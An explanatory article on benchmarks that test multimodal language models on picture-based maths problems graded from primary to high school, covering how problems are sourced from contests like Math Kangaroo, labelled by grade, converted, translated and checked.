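# Benchmarking multimodal language models on visual maths problems from primary school to high school

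## What a school-graded visual maths benchmark is

A school-graded visual maths benchmark is a fixed set of maths problems, most of them with pictures, each labelled with a school grade. Researchers give the problems to an AI system, count its correct answers at each grade, from first grade to the end of high school, and compare the results. Much of the material comes from the Math Kangaroo, a multiple-choice contest that began in France in 1991. *M3Kang* (Torres-Camps, Mitrani Hadida et al., 2026) reports that over six million pupils in more than 90 countries enter the contest each year.

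These benchmarks test vision-language models, which are language models that take both images and text as input (many papers call them multimodal language models). In the usual design, an image encoder cuts the picture into small square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A connecting layer converts these lists into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the picture and question as one sequence and writes its answer piece by piece. It will write a fluent answer even if the encoder missed a detail needed to solve the problem.

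Each question in a benchmark is called an item. It consists of a problem with its picture, any answer options, and the correct answer. An item's grade label is the school year, or range of years, it was written for. Accuracy is the share of items a model answers correctly, so 60 correct out of 120 is 50%.

An accuracy figure means little without the chance level, the accuracy of random guessing. Kangaroo items have five options, so chance is 20%. Guessing hardly ever works when a test asks for a number instead of a letter. *Measuring Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning with MATH-Vision Dataset* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports a chance level of 7.17% for its set, which mixes the two formats. Under the German contest rules printed in *Känguru 2021* (2021), a wrong answer loses a quarter of the item's points. A blind guess on a 4-point item therefore gains 4 points one time in five and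 loses 1 point the other four times, which averages to zero. Benchmarks rarely deduct points for wrong answers, so readers have to adjust for guessing themselves.

A model can also score below chance. Torres-Camps and colleagues measured 8.9% for MoonDream, a small open model, on English versions of Kangaroo problems. The model often failed to give its answer in the format the prompt required, and the scoring program counts an answer it cannot find as wrong.

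### One item, and two wrong answers

*Evaluating Large Vision-and-Language Models on Children's Mathematical Olympiads* (Cherian, Peng and colleagues, 2024) introduces SMART-840, a benchmark of 840 Kangaroo problems for grades 1 to 12. The paper opens with a third-grade puzzle. The picture shows four jigsaw pieces that fit together into a rectangle with a calculation on it, and the child has to give the result. The options are 6, 15, 18, 24 and 33. The assembled pieces show 13 + 2, so the answer is 15 (Math Kangaroo, *2021 Solutions Levels 3&4*).

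GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, correctly listed the symbols as 3, 2, 1 and a plus sign. It then tried sums of single digits, settled on 2 + 1 = 3, and chose 18. Google's Gemini-Pro described the task sensibly but gave the sum as 18 + 6 and chose 24. The sum 13 + 2 contains no 8 or 6, but 18 and 6 are both among the answer options, which is probably where those numbers came from.

In this puzzle, adding a two-digit number and a one-digit number made from the digits 1, 2 and 3 can only give 15, 24 or 33. All three totals are among the options, so a child who reads the symbols correctly still has to look at the shapes of the pieces to choose between 13 + 2, 21 + 3 and 31 + 2. GPT-4o answered 18, which no arrangement of the pieces can produce.

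Matematikksenteret's *Kengurukonkurransen Ecolier 2021* (2021), the Norwegian edition of the contest, has the same puzzle with slightly different options: 6, 15, 18, 23 and 32. Of these, 15 is the only total that the symbols can produce, so a solver can skip the jigsaw. Two numbers in the option list therefore determine whether the item tests spatial fitting or only the reading of four symbols.

### Three meanings of "graded"

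"Graded from primary to high school" can mean that problems are sorted by curriculum, by a competition's age bands or by measured difficulty, and these methods can place the same problem at different levels.

A curriculum label shows when schools teach a topic. The US Common Core standards place Pythagoras' theorem in grade 8, so a problem that needs the theorem belongs to grade 8 or later, even if its solution is short. MM-K12 (2025), whose problems span all school grades, has labels of this kind, and *A Survey of Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) lists it as a test of curriculum-level reasoning. These labels have a natural order because later topics use earlier ones.

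A competition label records the age group for which a committee set the paper. According to Panoramath's *Le Kangourou des Mathématiques* (2015), the Kangaroo contest's international association meets each year to pick 150 questions, for five levels, from about two thousand drafted by teachers. The committee judges what will suit and interest an age group, which is a looser criterion than what the group has learned. Matematikksenteret tells Norwegian teachers that the problems are examples of what might be good to work on, not of what pupils of that age should be able to solve. Within each paper, the setters also mark items as worth 3, 4 or 5 points, according to how difficult they expect them to be for that age.

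The 2021 contest used a jigsaw puzzle at several levels, which shows how the committee adapts a problem to different ages. A German version for years 5 and 6 has five pieces and answer options up to 203. The American version for levels 7 and 8, among the sample questions from Math Kangaroo (2025), also has five pieces, which read 2 − 102 when assembled, giving −100. Fitting the pieces together is much the same at both levels. Most of the added difficulty is in the arithmetic, which goes from a sum that an eight-year-old can do to a subtraction that needs negative numbers.

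Measured difficulty comes from pupils' answers. It is usually given as a difficulty index, the share of test-takers who get an item right, so a high value means an easy item. Cherian and colleagues had such data for nearly 30,000 American children a year. Of the three, only measured difficulty is based on observation, but it describes an item relative to the children who sat it. American pupils averaged between about 59% and 70% in every grade, so each paper was roughly as hard for its own age group as the other papers were for theirs. A second-grade item and an eleventh-grade item can therefore both have an index of 0.6 without being equally hard. Comparing them requires giving the same items to both age groups.

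Some benchmarks use other kinds of levels. MATH-Vision sorts its problems into five levels of difficulty, with Level 1 the easiest. *MAMath-Bench* (2026) rates problems as easy, medium or hard based on the length of the reasoning chain, the topic and whether there is a picture, so a "medium" item doesn't correspond to a particular age. A single label for a whole benchmark is even less precise. The comparison table in *MathNet* (2026) lists MATH-Vision as "High School", although Wang and colleagues illustrate it with questions from tests for elementary-school pupils.

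### How school years correspond

American schools number the years 1 to 12 after a kindergarten year, so the whole span is called K-12. Most of China follows a 6-3-3 pattern: six years of primary school, three of junior secondary and three of senior secondary. The Kangaroo groups years in pairs and gives each pair a French or English name, and International Olympiad Academy's *Categories* matches the names to grades. Norway shifts these bands to higher grades. The table shows these systems side by side, with typical ages.

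| US grades | Age | Chinese stage | Kangaroo level | Norwegian years for that level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 6–8 | Primary 1–2 | Pre-Ecolier | – |
| 3–4 | 8–10 | Primary 3–4 | Ecolier | 4–5 |
| 5–6 | 10–12 | Primary 5–6 | Benjamin | 6–8 |
| 7–8 | 12–14 | Junior secondary 1–2 | Cadet | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 14–16 | Junior secondary 3, senior secondary 1 | Junior | – |
| 11–12 | 16–18 | Senior secondary 2–3 | Student | – |

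School grades do not line up exactly across countries. American high school usually starts in grade 9, while Chinese senior secondary starts in year 10, so a ninth-year problem counts as high school in one country and junior secondary in the other. The five-piece jigsaw with the answer −100 is in the paper for levels 7 and 8 in the United States, but Matematikksenteret's *Kengurukonkurransen Cadet 2021* (2021) has it for years 9 and 10. In Germany the top paper covers years 11 to 13. A label such as "grade 9" is therefore ambiguous without a country, and for contest problems a difference of one or two years between two benchmarks may only reflect which national organiser supplied the papers.

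### From word problems to graded pictures

The first widely used school maths tests for language models had no pictures. GSM8K (2021) has about 8,500 grade-school word problems, and MATH (2021) has 12,500 harder ones at high-school and competition level. Tests with diagrams already existed, but most covered geometry. MathVista (2023) widened the range by combining 28 older picture datasets with three new ones, for a total of 6,141 examples according to *DIVA-GRPO* (2026). Models soon came close to human scores on it. Wang and colleagues then released MATH-Vision (2024), a set of 3,040 competition problems, and noted that the models that did best on MathVista failed questions written for elementary-school children. Neither set gave each item a school year. Cherian and colleagues had used Kangaroo puzzles for first and second grade in SMART-101 (2023), and SMART-840 (2024) extended this to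 all twelve grades and included children's results. *A Survey of Mathematical Reasoning* (Yan, Su and colleagues, 2024) suggested that future datasets concentrate on particular educational levels, and several did. MM-K12 and *GSM8K-V*, which redraws the GSM8K problems as everyday scenes, followed in 2025. M3Kang, released in January 2026, has 1,747 Kangaroo problems with translations into 108 languages.

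### What a grade label leads one to expect

Grade labels imply an order, so people take for granted that a pupil in grade 12 can do first-grade work. Cherian and colleagues extend this assumption to any system that reasons about maths as people do. They predict that it should score higher on problems for lower grades and, within a grade, do worse on the problems that children find hard.

Whether students who can solve later-grade problems can also solve earlier ones depends on what "graded" means. With curriculum labels, this follows almost by logic, because someone who can use the Pythagorean theorem in grade 8 has to know about squares and sums. With competition labels, it is a plausible guess about people. No topic in the later papers requires being able to fit a jigsaw together. A seventeen-year-old can do the third-grade puzzle because of years of practice, in and out of school, at seeing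 how shapes fit, and the label depends on that practice.

Models learn from an enormous body of text and images more or less at once, not in school order, and no one makes sure that they can trace a path through a maze before they meet probability. One of the 5-point sample questions from Math Kangaroo for levels 11 and 12 describes a game that ends when one player is 3 points ahead. Player A leads by 1, and each player is equally likely to win each point. The task is to find the probability that A wins. This probability rises in six equal steps from 0, when A is 3 behind, to 1, when A is 3 ahead. A lead of 1 is the fourth step, so the answer is 4/6, or 2/3. Most adults would find this much harder than the jigsaw, but the problem is stated entirely in words and the method is a standard textbook result about random walks.

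It is an open question whether problems labelled "first grade" are easy for a model, and a graded benchmark can test this. In early results, Cherian and colleagues reported that several models from 2024 did better on problems for teenagers than on problems for young children. Torres-Camps and colleagues, using somewhat later models, found that accuracy did not follow grade level. Better scores on problems for older students could come from the models, from the pictures, or from labels that never measured difficulty on a common scale, so the labels need checking before these results are taken as evidence of how models reason.

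## Choosing the problems and their grade labels

Benchmark builders usually take problems from question banks, exam papers, contests or international school surveys rather than writing their own, and the grade label usually comes with the problem. Practice websites and contest committees judge grade level differently, so the meaning of a grade-by-grade result depends a good deal on where the problems came from.

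### Question banks that follow the curriculum

Schools and tutoring companies use online banks of exercises sorted by year and topic. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *CMMaTH* from a private database of about a million Chinese school questions. They drew 45,000 questions with pictures, in roughly equal numbers from primary, junior secondary and senior secondary school, and then 34,000 more with flowcharts, statistical charts and geometry diagrams to widen the range of pictures. They removed questions that had no picture in the question itself, had several pictures, or had one picture but could be answered without it. The remaining 23,856 questions each have a standard answer, a worked solution and tags for the part of the curriculum they test.

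*MV-MATH* (2025) is a benchmark of 2,009 maths questions from real school settings, each with several pictures. The questions are multiple-choice or free-form and are labelled by difficulty and subject.

*MM-MATH* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2024) covers only the three years of Chinese junior secondary school. Its problems come from the 2021–22 school year and were taken from the 21st Century Education Network, one of the country's largest question banks for schools. It includes problems that have a picture and ask for a calculation, and leaves out proofs and drawing tasks. Of the 5,929 problems, 682 are for grade 7, 2,590 for grade 8 and 2,657 for grade 9. The platform also supplied pupils' success rates.

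The biggest collection is American and comes from *Measuring Vision-Language STEM Skills of Neural Models* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2024). Most of its questions are from IXL, a website where pupils practise one skill at a time. The set also covers science, technology and engineering, but 858,859 of its 1,073,146 questions are maths. These cover 351 skills, such as matching analogue clocks to digital ones or recognising trapezoids, from pre-kindergarten to grade 8. That makes about 2,450 questions per skill, so much of the set probably consists of the same exercises with different numbers and shapes. The repetition helps to measure precisely whether a model can read a clock, but the number of skills is a better guide to how much school maths the set covers.

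The main advantage of a question bank is that researchers can trace wrong answers to a topic. Li and colleagues kept 2,299 curriculum points as tags, so they can report that a model fails on, say, stem-and-leaf plots. With contest problems, they could report only that it fails in grade 9.

### Official exams

Exam papers have a known date and a known group of candidates. Huti, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026) collected 701 picture questions for *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* from two public exams taken around the end of primary school. Some come from Zambia's Grade 7 leaving exam in four years between 2018 and 2022. The others come from nine years of the Class 6 entrance test for the Jawahar Navodaya Vidyalayas, a network of boarding schools run by the Indian government. Each question has four options and hardly any text. Typical tasks are completing a pattern, finding the odd one out and matching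 a shape to its rotated copy.

The researchers left photocopying blemishes in the pictures because pupils and teachers would upload such pictures too. They do not release the images or answers, to keep the questions out of training data.

Official exams don't always follow the curriculum closely. The Zambian questions come from Special Paper 2, which tests aptitude beyond the school subjects and informs decisions about secondary school places. A model's score on them is therefore weak evidence of whether it knows what Zambian seventh-graders have learned in maths lessons.

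### Competitions

Most benchmarks that run from primary school to the end of high school use the Math Kangaroo. Cherian and colleagues chose it because it has papers for every grade, while other well-known contests, such as the International Mathematical Olympiad, are for older pupils. Its problems also need no advanced topics such as calculus.

The American Math Kangaroo contest has six papers a year, one for each pair of grades, with 168 problems in all. Grades 1 to 4 get 24 questions and grades 5 to 12 get 30, and children have 75 minutes. The questions come in three equal blocks worth 3, 4 and 5 points a question, so a perfect paper earns 96 or 120 points. According to Math Kangaroo USA's *Engaging Problems and Enjoyable Solutions*, a problem has to fit curricular guidelines for the grade but should not be a typical textbook exercise. American organisers add up the points for correct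 answers. In Catalonia, as in Germany, pupils lose points for wrong answers, so they leave questions blank when they are unsure, and their results need correcting before they are compared with American ones.

SMART-840 consists of all 840 problems from the American papers of 2020 to 2024, 168 from each year. Because Cherian and colleagues included every problem, no one can suspect them of picking those that models find hard. They started with 2020 because the statistics they needed on children's answers do not exist for earlier years.

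For M3Kang, Torres-Camps and colleagues used the Catalan papers from 2007 to 2024, leaving out problems with specifically Catalan terms in the pictures or answers. Of the dataset's 1,747 problems, 932 have a figure. The Catalan mathematical society also gave them the results of over 68,000 pupils aged 10 to 18 on 114 of the 2024 problems.

*Evaluating Visual Mathematics in Multimodal LLMs* (Igualde-Sáez, Rhomrasi and colleagues, 2025) uses a third Kangaroo collection, which covers 2014 to 2024 in English, French, Spanish and Catalan. The competition papers come from organisers in Australia, France, Spain and the Valencian region. The organisers choose their own questions, so if a model does better in Spanish than in French, the Spanish questions may have been easier. Torres-Camps and colleagues avoid this problem by translating a single pool of questions.

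*Can Large Language Models Win the International Mathematical Games?* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2025) uses a different contest, the International Championship of Mathematical and Logical Games, whose participants range from eight-year-olds to adults over 25. Its benchmark, MathGames, has 2,183 problems from the Italian rounds, translated into English. Of these, 794 have pictures, and none has answer options.

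Contests also produce new problems every year. MathArena, an ETH Zurich project that tests models on recent competitions, uses problems from the 2025 Kangaroo contest.

### International surveys

Pupils or their teachers choose whether they enter contests, whereas international surveys test representative samples of pupils. TIMSS, the Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study, tests pupils in their fourth and eighth years of school. PISA, the OECD's survey, tests fifteen-year-olds whatever grade they are in.

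Both surveys publish some of their questions and keep others secret for reuse, so benchmark builders have few to collect. Torres-Camps and colleagues list PISA-Bench (2025) as having 732 problems in six languages, translated automatically from a common pool. That is 122 different questions, not all of them maths. The surveys are also poorly suited to studying how accuracy changes with grade, because TIMSS covers only two grades and PISA a single age.

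### The sets compared

In the table, "with a figure" means that an item has a picture in the question or the options, though solvers do not always need the picture.

| Benchmark | Described by | Items | Grades or ages | With a figure | Answers | Language | Pupils' results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMMaTH | Li and colleagues | 23,856 | Grades 1–12 | All | Multiple choice and free-form | Chinese, with an English version | No |
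| MM-MATH | Sun and colleagues | 5,929 | Grades 7–9 | All | Open | English, from Chinese | Success rates |
| STEM, maths part | Shen and colleagues | 858,859 | Pre-kindergarten to grade 8 | All | Multiple choice | English | No |
| Visual Reasoning Benchmark | Huti and colleagues | 701 | End of primary school | All | 4 options | Hardly any text | No, three adults |
| SMART-840 | Cherian and colleagues | 840 | Grades 1–12 | About 69% | 5 options | English | Every item |
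| M3Kang | Torres-Camps and colleagues | 1,747 | Ages 10–18 | 53% | 5 options | 108 languages, from Catalan | 114 items |
| Four-country Kangaroo set | Igualde-Sáez and colleagues | Not reported | Ages 6–18 | Not reported | Multiple choice | English, French, Spanish, Catalan | No |
| MathGames | Cocchieri and colleagues | 2,183 | Ages 8 to over 25 | 36% | Open | English, from Italian | Total scores, 2024 |
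| MATH-Vision | Wang and colleagues | 3,040 | Five levels, no grades | All | Mixed | English | No, adults only |

Only SMART-840 covers all twelve grades and has children's results for every problem. It is also one of the smallest sets. Grades 1 and 2 share 120 problems, so an accuracy near 50% on them has a margin of error of about ±9 percentage points.

### How a problem gets its grade

In MM-MATH, each problem's label is the school year in which Chinese pupils meet it. In the STEM set, grades are assigned by skill, so every question about matching clocks has the grade that IXL gave that skill, however hard the particular clock face is to read.

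Exam labels need more care. The "Class 6" in the Indian test's name is the class that candidates want to enter, and they sit the test in Class 5. Zambian pupils take their exam at the end of Grade 7, so the labels are one year apart but the children are about two school years apart. Each exam also covers only one point in a child's schooling, so the set cannot show a grade gradient (how accuracy changes from the lowest school years to the highest).

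In SMART-840, two grades share each test paper, so the twelve grades cover only six different sets of problems. A chart of results by grade can show twelve different groups of children, but if a model's scores for grades 7 and 8 differ, the difference comes from running the same problems twice.

Level names differ between countries, as in the Norwegian papers. In France, "Écolier" means ages 10 to 11, according to Igualde-Sáez and colleagues. The Spanish and Valencian papers in their study have a separate level for each school year from age 12 to 18, whereas Australia has one level for every two years.

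MathGames has a more unusual structure, because its age groups share problems. The Italian final of 2017 had a single sheet with 18 problems in order of difficulty:

- ages 11 to 13 solved problems 1 to 10;
- ages 13 to 15 solved problems 1 to 12;
- ages 15 to 18 solved problems 3 to 14;
- ages 18 to 20 solved problems 5 to 16;
- the two oldest groups solved all 18.

The problem counts for the benchmark's seven age groups add up to 6,510, so each problem belongs to three groups on average. Problems that several ages solve (common items) show directly how much better older pupils are at the same task, but they also make a model's scores for neighbouring ages look more alike. In 2017, ages 13 to 15 and ages 15 to 18 had ten of their twelve problems in common. A model's scores for these two groups can differ only through problems 1 and 2 for the younger group and 13 and 14 for the older, so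 the gap cannot exceed 2/12, or about 17 percentage points.

Torres-Camps and colleagues did the opposite with shared problems, keeping only the lowest-level copy of any Kangaroo problem that appeared at several levels. This stops a problem from counting twice. However, a problem that two levels share is likely to be among the harder ones for the younger pupils and the easier ones for the older pupils, so removing it from the older pupils' paper leaves that paper harder than the one they sat. The filtering also removed many problems. The 114 problems with pupils' results are spread over eight levels, which is about 14 per level, or roughly half a paper.

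Some well-known sets don't label problems by school year. *MathVista* (2023) sorts its source datasets into elementary school, high school, college and "not applicable", with no category for the years between elementary and high school. *MATH-Vision* has only five difficulty levels, and neither its project page nor the paper's abstract explains how problems were assigned to them. Level 1 therefore cannot be treated as "lower primary" unless someone checks the contest each problem came from.

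### Labels within a grade

The points for each Kangaroo problem are a second label, because they rank problems within an exam paper. According to Math Kangaroo USA, 3-point questions test fundamental skills, 4-point questions need more problem-solving, and 5-point questions are meant to test critical thinking and creativity.

A problem's points depend on what children of that age know. In a 5-point problem for grades 5 and 6 from 2025, Sara has three times as many chocolate bars as Sanaz. She gives Sanaz a quarter of her bars and then has six more than Sanaz. The question is how many more she had at first. Children at this age have not learned to write equations, so the organisers solve it with a drawing. They split Sara's bars into twelve equal parts and Sanaz's into four parts of the same size. After the gift, Sara has nine parts and Sanaz has seven. The difference of two parts is six bars,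 so each part is three bars, and the original difference of eight parts was 24 bars.

The problem takes two lines with algebra. If Sanaz starts with x bars, the difference after the gift is 9x/4 − 7x/4 = x/2. Setting this equal to 6 gives x = 12, so the original difference, 2x, is 24. Language models can use algebra whatever grade the problem is for, so there is no reason to expect this one to be hard for them.

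In MM-MATH, Sun and colleagues label a problem easy if pupils' actual scoring rate is above 85%, medium if it is between 70% and 85%, and hard if it is below 70%. Three quarters of the problems are medium and only 378 are easy. Like any measured difficulty, these labels depend on which pupils attempted the problem, presumably those in its own grade.

### What the choice of source distorts

**Puzzles or school maths.** SMART-840 takes its problems from the Kangaroo contest, which rewards clever use of simple knowledge. About 31% of them are geometry, 27% numbers, 15.5% algebra and 26% logic puzzles, which few schools teach as a topic. A good score on the grade 11–12 paper does not show that a model can handle the calculus or analytic geometry that pupils of that age learn. CMMaTH has 3,060 analytic geometry pictures and is a much better choice for testing that.

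CMMaTH contains 3,120 flowcharts, because Chinese schools have taught pupils to read them in maths lessons. A model that does badly on them has a gap in its knowledge of the Chinese maths curriculum, but pupils in other countries may never study the topic.

A reversed grade gradient, in which accuracy rises with grade, can arise solely because a smaller share of the problems for older pupils have pictures. In SMART-840, fewer than 20% of the problems for grades 1 to 4 are text-only, compared with about 52% in grades 11 and 12. Suppose a model solves 80% of text-only problems and 40% of problems with pictures at every grade. If 20% of the problems for young children are text-only, it scores 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 40 = 48% on their papers. In grades 11 and 12 it scores 0.52 × 80 + 0.48 × 40, or about 61%, which is 13 points higher even though its ability is the same.

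In MathGames, by contrast, Cocchieri and colleagues count pictures with 52% of the problems for ages 8 to 10 and about 32% of those for ages 15 to 20. The share rises to 44% for adults over 25, probably because adults also get the problems for younger groups. Two contest-based benchmarks can therefore have different gradients simply because they use pictures differently.

Figures are also more common in some topics than in others. In M3Kang, 513 of the 603 geometry problems have a figure, but only 24 of the 178 algebra problems do. A test paper with fewer figures is therefore likely to have less geometry, and a score on it reflects both differences.

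Some problems include a picture that isn't needed to solve them, so counting pictures does not establish how many problems need one. A 2025 Kangaroo problem for grades 3 and 4 asks how much food the smallest of six sheep gets if the total is 210 grams and the smallest gets twice as much as each of the others. The problem comes with a drawing of the sheep, but the text is enough to solve it. The food divides into seven portions of 30 grams, and the smallest sheep gets two of them, or 60 grams. M3Kang's test for a figure asks a model whether the image contains one, so it would count this problem as figure-based. Li and colleagues' filter is meant to remove such problems.

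Strict filters can remove a much larger share of the questions for some ages than for others. Li and colleagues drew 14,000 primary school questions for CMMaTH, but the finished set has only 800, less than 6% of that number. The set also has 17,972 senior secondary questions, three quarters of the total. An average over all of CMMaTH therefore mostly reflects performance on questions from the last three years of school, and the 800 primary questions are spread over six grades.

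## Turning exam papers into test items

Exam papers usually come as PDFs, with several problems, their drawings and the instructions on one page. A benchmark needs each problem as a separate item, with an answer that a program can compare with a model's. Mistakes in this conversion raise or lower the models' scores. Torres-Camps and colleagues describe the conversion for M3Kang in enough detail to follow a problem from the Catalan exam paper to the finished item.

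### Cutting problems out of the page

The researchers turned the pages into images and drew a box by hand around each question. They also extracted the text and corrected the extraction errors. They then wrote the corrected Catalan text back into the image, inside the box, using a program that can put text in any other language in the same place. Every item has an image of the whole problem and a separate text version of the question.

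For MathGames, Cocchieri and colleagues left more of the cutting to software. They used a library that extracts images from a PDF without recompressing them, which preserves their quality. They kept the low-resolution images found in some older papers. Problems and solutions were in separate files, so they matched them by hand. They left out the 1994, 1995 and 1997 exams, which had no solutions.

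For the Visual Reasoning Benchmark, Huti and colleagues cropped every question by hand in an ordinary PDF viewer and saved it as a black-and-white image. A teaching expert then removed irrelevant lines, such as instructions for filling in the answer booklet.

If someone draws the box too tight, the item loses an option or the edge of a diagram. Models will usually answer it anyway, so the fault is easy to miss until someone compares the item with the original page or several strong models fail on a problem that looks easy. A figure that is missing altogether is easier to notice, because a model may refuse to answer. *Seeing Is Solving*, a paper on maths problems that depend on an image, recommends that systems treat such refusals as a sign of missing context and ask for the figure. Benchmark builders can also use refusals to find items that have lost their pictures.

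### Finding damaged items with a language model

Checking thousands of items by eye is slow, so Torres-Camps and colleagues had a language model look for damage first. The model received the image and the text version of each problem and had to reply with one label, "corrupted" or "not corrupted". The prompt listed four reasons for calling an item corrupted:

- it includes the answer;
- it has garbled text or formatting faults;
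- it hides important visual information;
- the image and the text do not match.

People then looked at every flagged item and corrected the faults. After translating the set into English, the researchers repeated the check until none of the items the model flagged had a fault.

They then compared the whole English set with the Catalan by hand and rated each translation from 1 (unusable) to 4 (perfect). A second person rechecked everything rated 1 or 2. This review removed 42 mistranslated problems, a little over 2% of the set. All 42 had passed the automatic check, even though it also covered translation by then. The check also cannot detect a wrong answer key, because the prompt gives the model only the problem.

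A translation could get a 2 for depending too much on its image to make sense, which is an odd rule for a visual benchmark because many good visual problems do the same. With only 42 removals in total, the effect on M3Kang must be small, but a stricter review with the same rule would remove the items that most need their pictures.

### What the model receives

In M3Kang's tests, the model receives both the image and the text version of the question. Torres-Camps and colleagues chose this to test reasoning rather than the ability to read print.

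MathArena's Kangaroo 2025 set does the opposite, giving the model each problem only as an image. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) explain that they compared public versions of the 2025 contest and picked the Albanian one because its pictures were the clearest. They translated its 168 problems into English and made one high-resolution screenshot of each, containing the question, figure and options.

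The two designs can give different scores for the same problem. A model that misreads a number in the picture can still find it in the text in M3Kang's format, but not in MathArena's. A screenshot makes even a problem stated entirely in words partly a reading test. The difference matters less for puzzles like the jigsaw, where the numbers appear only on the pieces.

Neither design helps when the text already contains the information in the picture. One of the illustrated MathGames problems shows a pyramid of tennis balls and asks how many layers it has if it uses 7,714 balls. The text explains that the top layer has one ball, the next has four, the third has nine, and so on, so the solver only has to add square numbers until they reach 7,714. The sum of the first n squares is n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/6, which equals 7,714 when n = 28, so the pyramid has 28 layers. Cocchieri and colleagues count the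 problem as multimodal, although its drawing is as unnecessary as the one in the sheep problem. Benchmark builders can find such items by testing models on them without the pictures, since the models will do just as well.

Huti and colleagues largely avoided this problem by choosing questions with hardly any text. MathArena's builders looked for the cleanest copy, whereas Huti and colleagues left the images unsharpened and kept the photocopying flaws that classroom copies have. They labelled each flaw by how much it could affect a pupil. A minor flaw might be a mouse cursor caught in the picture. A medium flaw, such as a shape rotated by slightly the wrong angle, could confuse a pupil, although one option is still clearly correct.

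Across all the models tested, average accuracy was 38% on clean items and about 30% on items with medium flaws. The best models' accuracy fell the most. Huti and colleagues take this as a sign that strong models rely on fine visual detail, which small flaws disturb. Part of the pattern has simpler explanations. Weak models were already close to the 25% that guessing gives, so their accuracy could not fall much further. The clean and flawed items are also different questions, and the flawed ones may be harder for other reasons. Running the same questions in clean and photocopied versions would separate the effect of the flaws from differences between the questions.

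### Translating the words inside the picture

A program translates each M3Kang question and writes the new text into the original box, changing the line breaks to fit. It does not translate words inside the drawing, so Torres-Camps and colleagues excluded problems with Catalan terms in the pictures or answers.

They could check the English by hand, but not another 106 languages, so they used back-translation. After a program translates a problem into Swahili, for example, four other translation models each translate it back into the original language, and a program compares the results with the original wording. If the wording comes back almost unchanged, the Swahili version has probably kept the meaning.

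The comparison uses chrF++, a score that measures how many short runs of characters, single words and pairs of words two texts share. Scores range from 0 for texts with nothing in common to 1 for identical texts. Each problem gets the highest of its four scores, so one poor back-translator doesn't exclude a good translation. Each language's set leaves out problems that score below 0.625, and a smaller "high quality" set contains only problems that score at least 0.85.

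The score measures wording, which is only a rough guide to meaning. If the question "How many blue cubes are there?" comes back as "How many blue dice are there?", five of the six words match, although the meaning has changed. That mistranslation scores higher than "What is the number of blue cubes?", which keeps the meaning but shares only two of its seven words with the original.

Torres-Camps and colleagues derived the 0.625 threshold using general sentences that already had human translations. For each machine translation, they measured its overlap with the human version and its score after back-translation, and the first number was typically about 0.8 times the second. They wanted translations that would score at least 0.5 against a human version, so they set the threshold at 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. They describe the choice of 0.5 as arbitrary, though good systems reach about that level in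 widely used languages.

For individual sentences, the two scores agreed only weakly, with rank correlations (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none) from 0.15 for Spanish to 0.42 for German. Agreement was stronger when people rated 140 real problems translated into Spanish, French, Korean and Basque from 0 to 10. The correlation between their ratings and the automatic score was between 0.73 and 0.87, and very few bad translations had high scores. However, the researchers had picked the 140 problems to cover the whole range of scores, including very poor translations, so the agreement is probably weaker among translations that pass the filter.

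The number of problems that pass varies greatly between languages. The table gives examples, out of a possible 1,747.

| Language | Score of at least 0.625 | Score of at least 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1,702 | 1,427 |
| Esperanto | 1,699 | 1,213 |
| Arabic | 1,646 | 163 |
| German | 1,420 | 716 |
| Japanese | 1,124 | 136 |
| Lithuanian | 1,042 | 234 |
| Lingala | 410 | 38 |
| Nuer | 110 | 2 |

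Esperanto has almost nine times as many "high quality" problems as Japanese. A more likely reason than much better machine translation is that Esperanto's vocabulary and sentence structure are close to those of western European languages, so more of the original wording is preserved when a problem is translated back. The stricter set therefore partly selects for similarity between languages.

The filter can also change how hard the remaining problems are. To test this, Torres-Camps and colleagues compared models' accuracy in English on the problems kept in each of 16 languages with their accuracy in English on the full set. For the most capable models, the two differed significantly for four languages, Lingala, Tsonga, Estonian and Lithuanian, and the researchers left these out of their language comparison. These four had lost the most problems, keeping at most 60%, while the other twelve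 kept about 74% or more. Across the whole dataset, 51 of the 108 languages kept no more problems than Lithuanian, so scores in nearly half of M3Kang's languages may partly reflect which problems the filter kept.

Using only the problems kept in every language would be fairer but would leave few. If each of 12 languages kept a random 80% of the problems, only about 120 (1,747 × 0.8¹²) would be in all twelve sets. The English version is the safest choice for studying grades, because people reviewed all of it and the filter removed nothing.

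### Errors that survive translation

Some translation errors barely alter the wording but change the answer. One MathGames puzzle asks solvers to fill in a number so that a sentence correctly states how many times it contains the letter "e". The answer is ten in Italian but six in English, so Cocchieri and colleagues changed the answer key. Back-translation would not catch this problem, because it would reproduce the Italian sentence almost word for word.

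Cocchieri and colleagues translated their problems with GPT-4o, and a bilingual reviewer rated each translation from 1 to 3. Reviewers corrected only translations rated 1, the lowest rating. Some faults remain in the paper's printed examples. One problem tells solvers to use "1,414" for √2, keeping the Italian decimal comma, which in English makes the number one thousand four hundred and fourteen. This is unlikely to mislead a model that knows the value of √2.

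A more serious fault is in a question about a clock that beeps every 10 hours and has just beeped at 10 in the morning. In the English version, the solver must find how long it will be until the clock beeps again at "10 a.m.", with the added remark that this may be in the morning or in the evening. The answer key gives 60 hours, which is 10 in the evening. A model that takes "10 a.m." literally should get 120, the smallest multiple of both 10 and 24, and would be marked wrong. The Italian version probably had just "10 o'clock".

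Errors like this show up when a model solves a problem in the original language but fails on the translation. To find them, builders need to keep the original version of every item and test models on both versions.

### Checking the answers

A benchmark's answer key can contain errors even when the contest publishes its answers. Someone can match a solution to the wrong problem, or the solution itself can be wrong. One MathGames problem gave lengths in metres and asked for an area in square metres, but its solution was 84 square centimetres. Cocchieri and colleagues rewrote the problem in centimetres.

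Huti and colleagues checked their answer key by having three markers, two of them education experts, independently solve every question. Markers could record a refusal if they thought no option was correct. The researchers dropped 34 questions because no answer had a majority or at least two markers had refused. They removed 10 more for serious errors, nine with corrupted or incorrect images and one with a fault in how the question was presented. Of the 701 that remained, all three markers agreed on the answer to 658, and two agreed on the answer to the other 43.

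A two-out-of-three majority is weak evidence by itself. If three people guess among four options, at least two of them will agree five times in eight. The refusal option helps, because markers who see no correct answer don't have to guess. Huti and colleagues kept the 43 split questions, about 6% of the benchmark, reasoning that they were probably harder and that one marker got each of them wrong, but some may be ambiguous instead.

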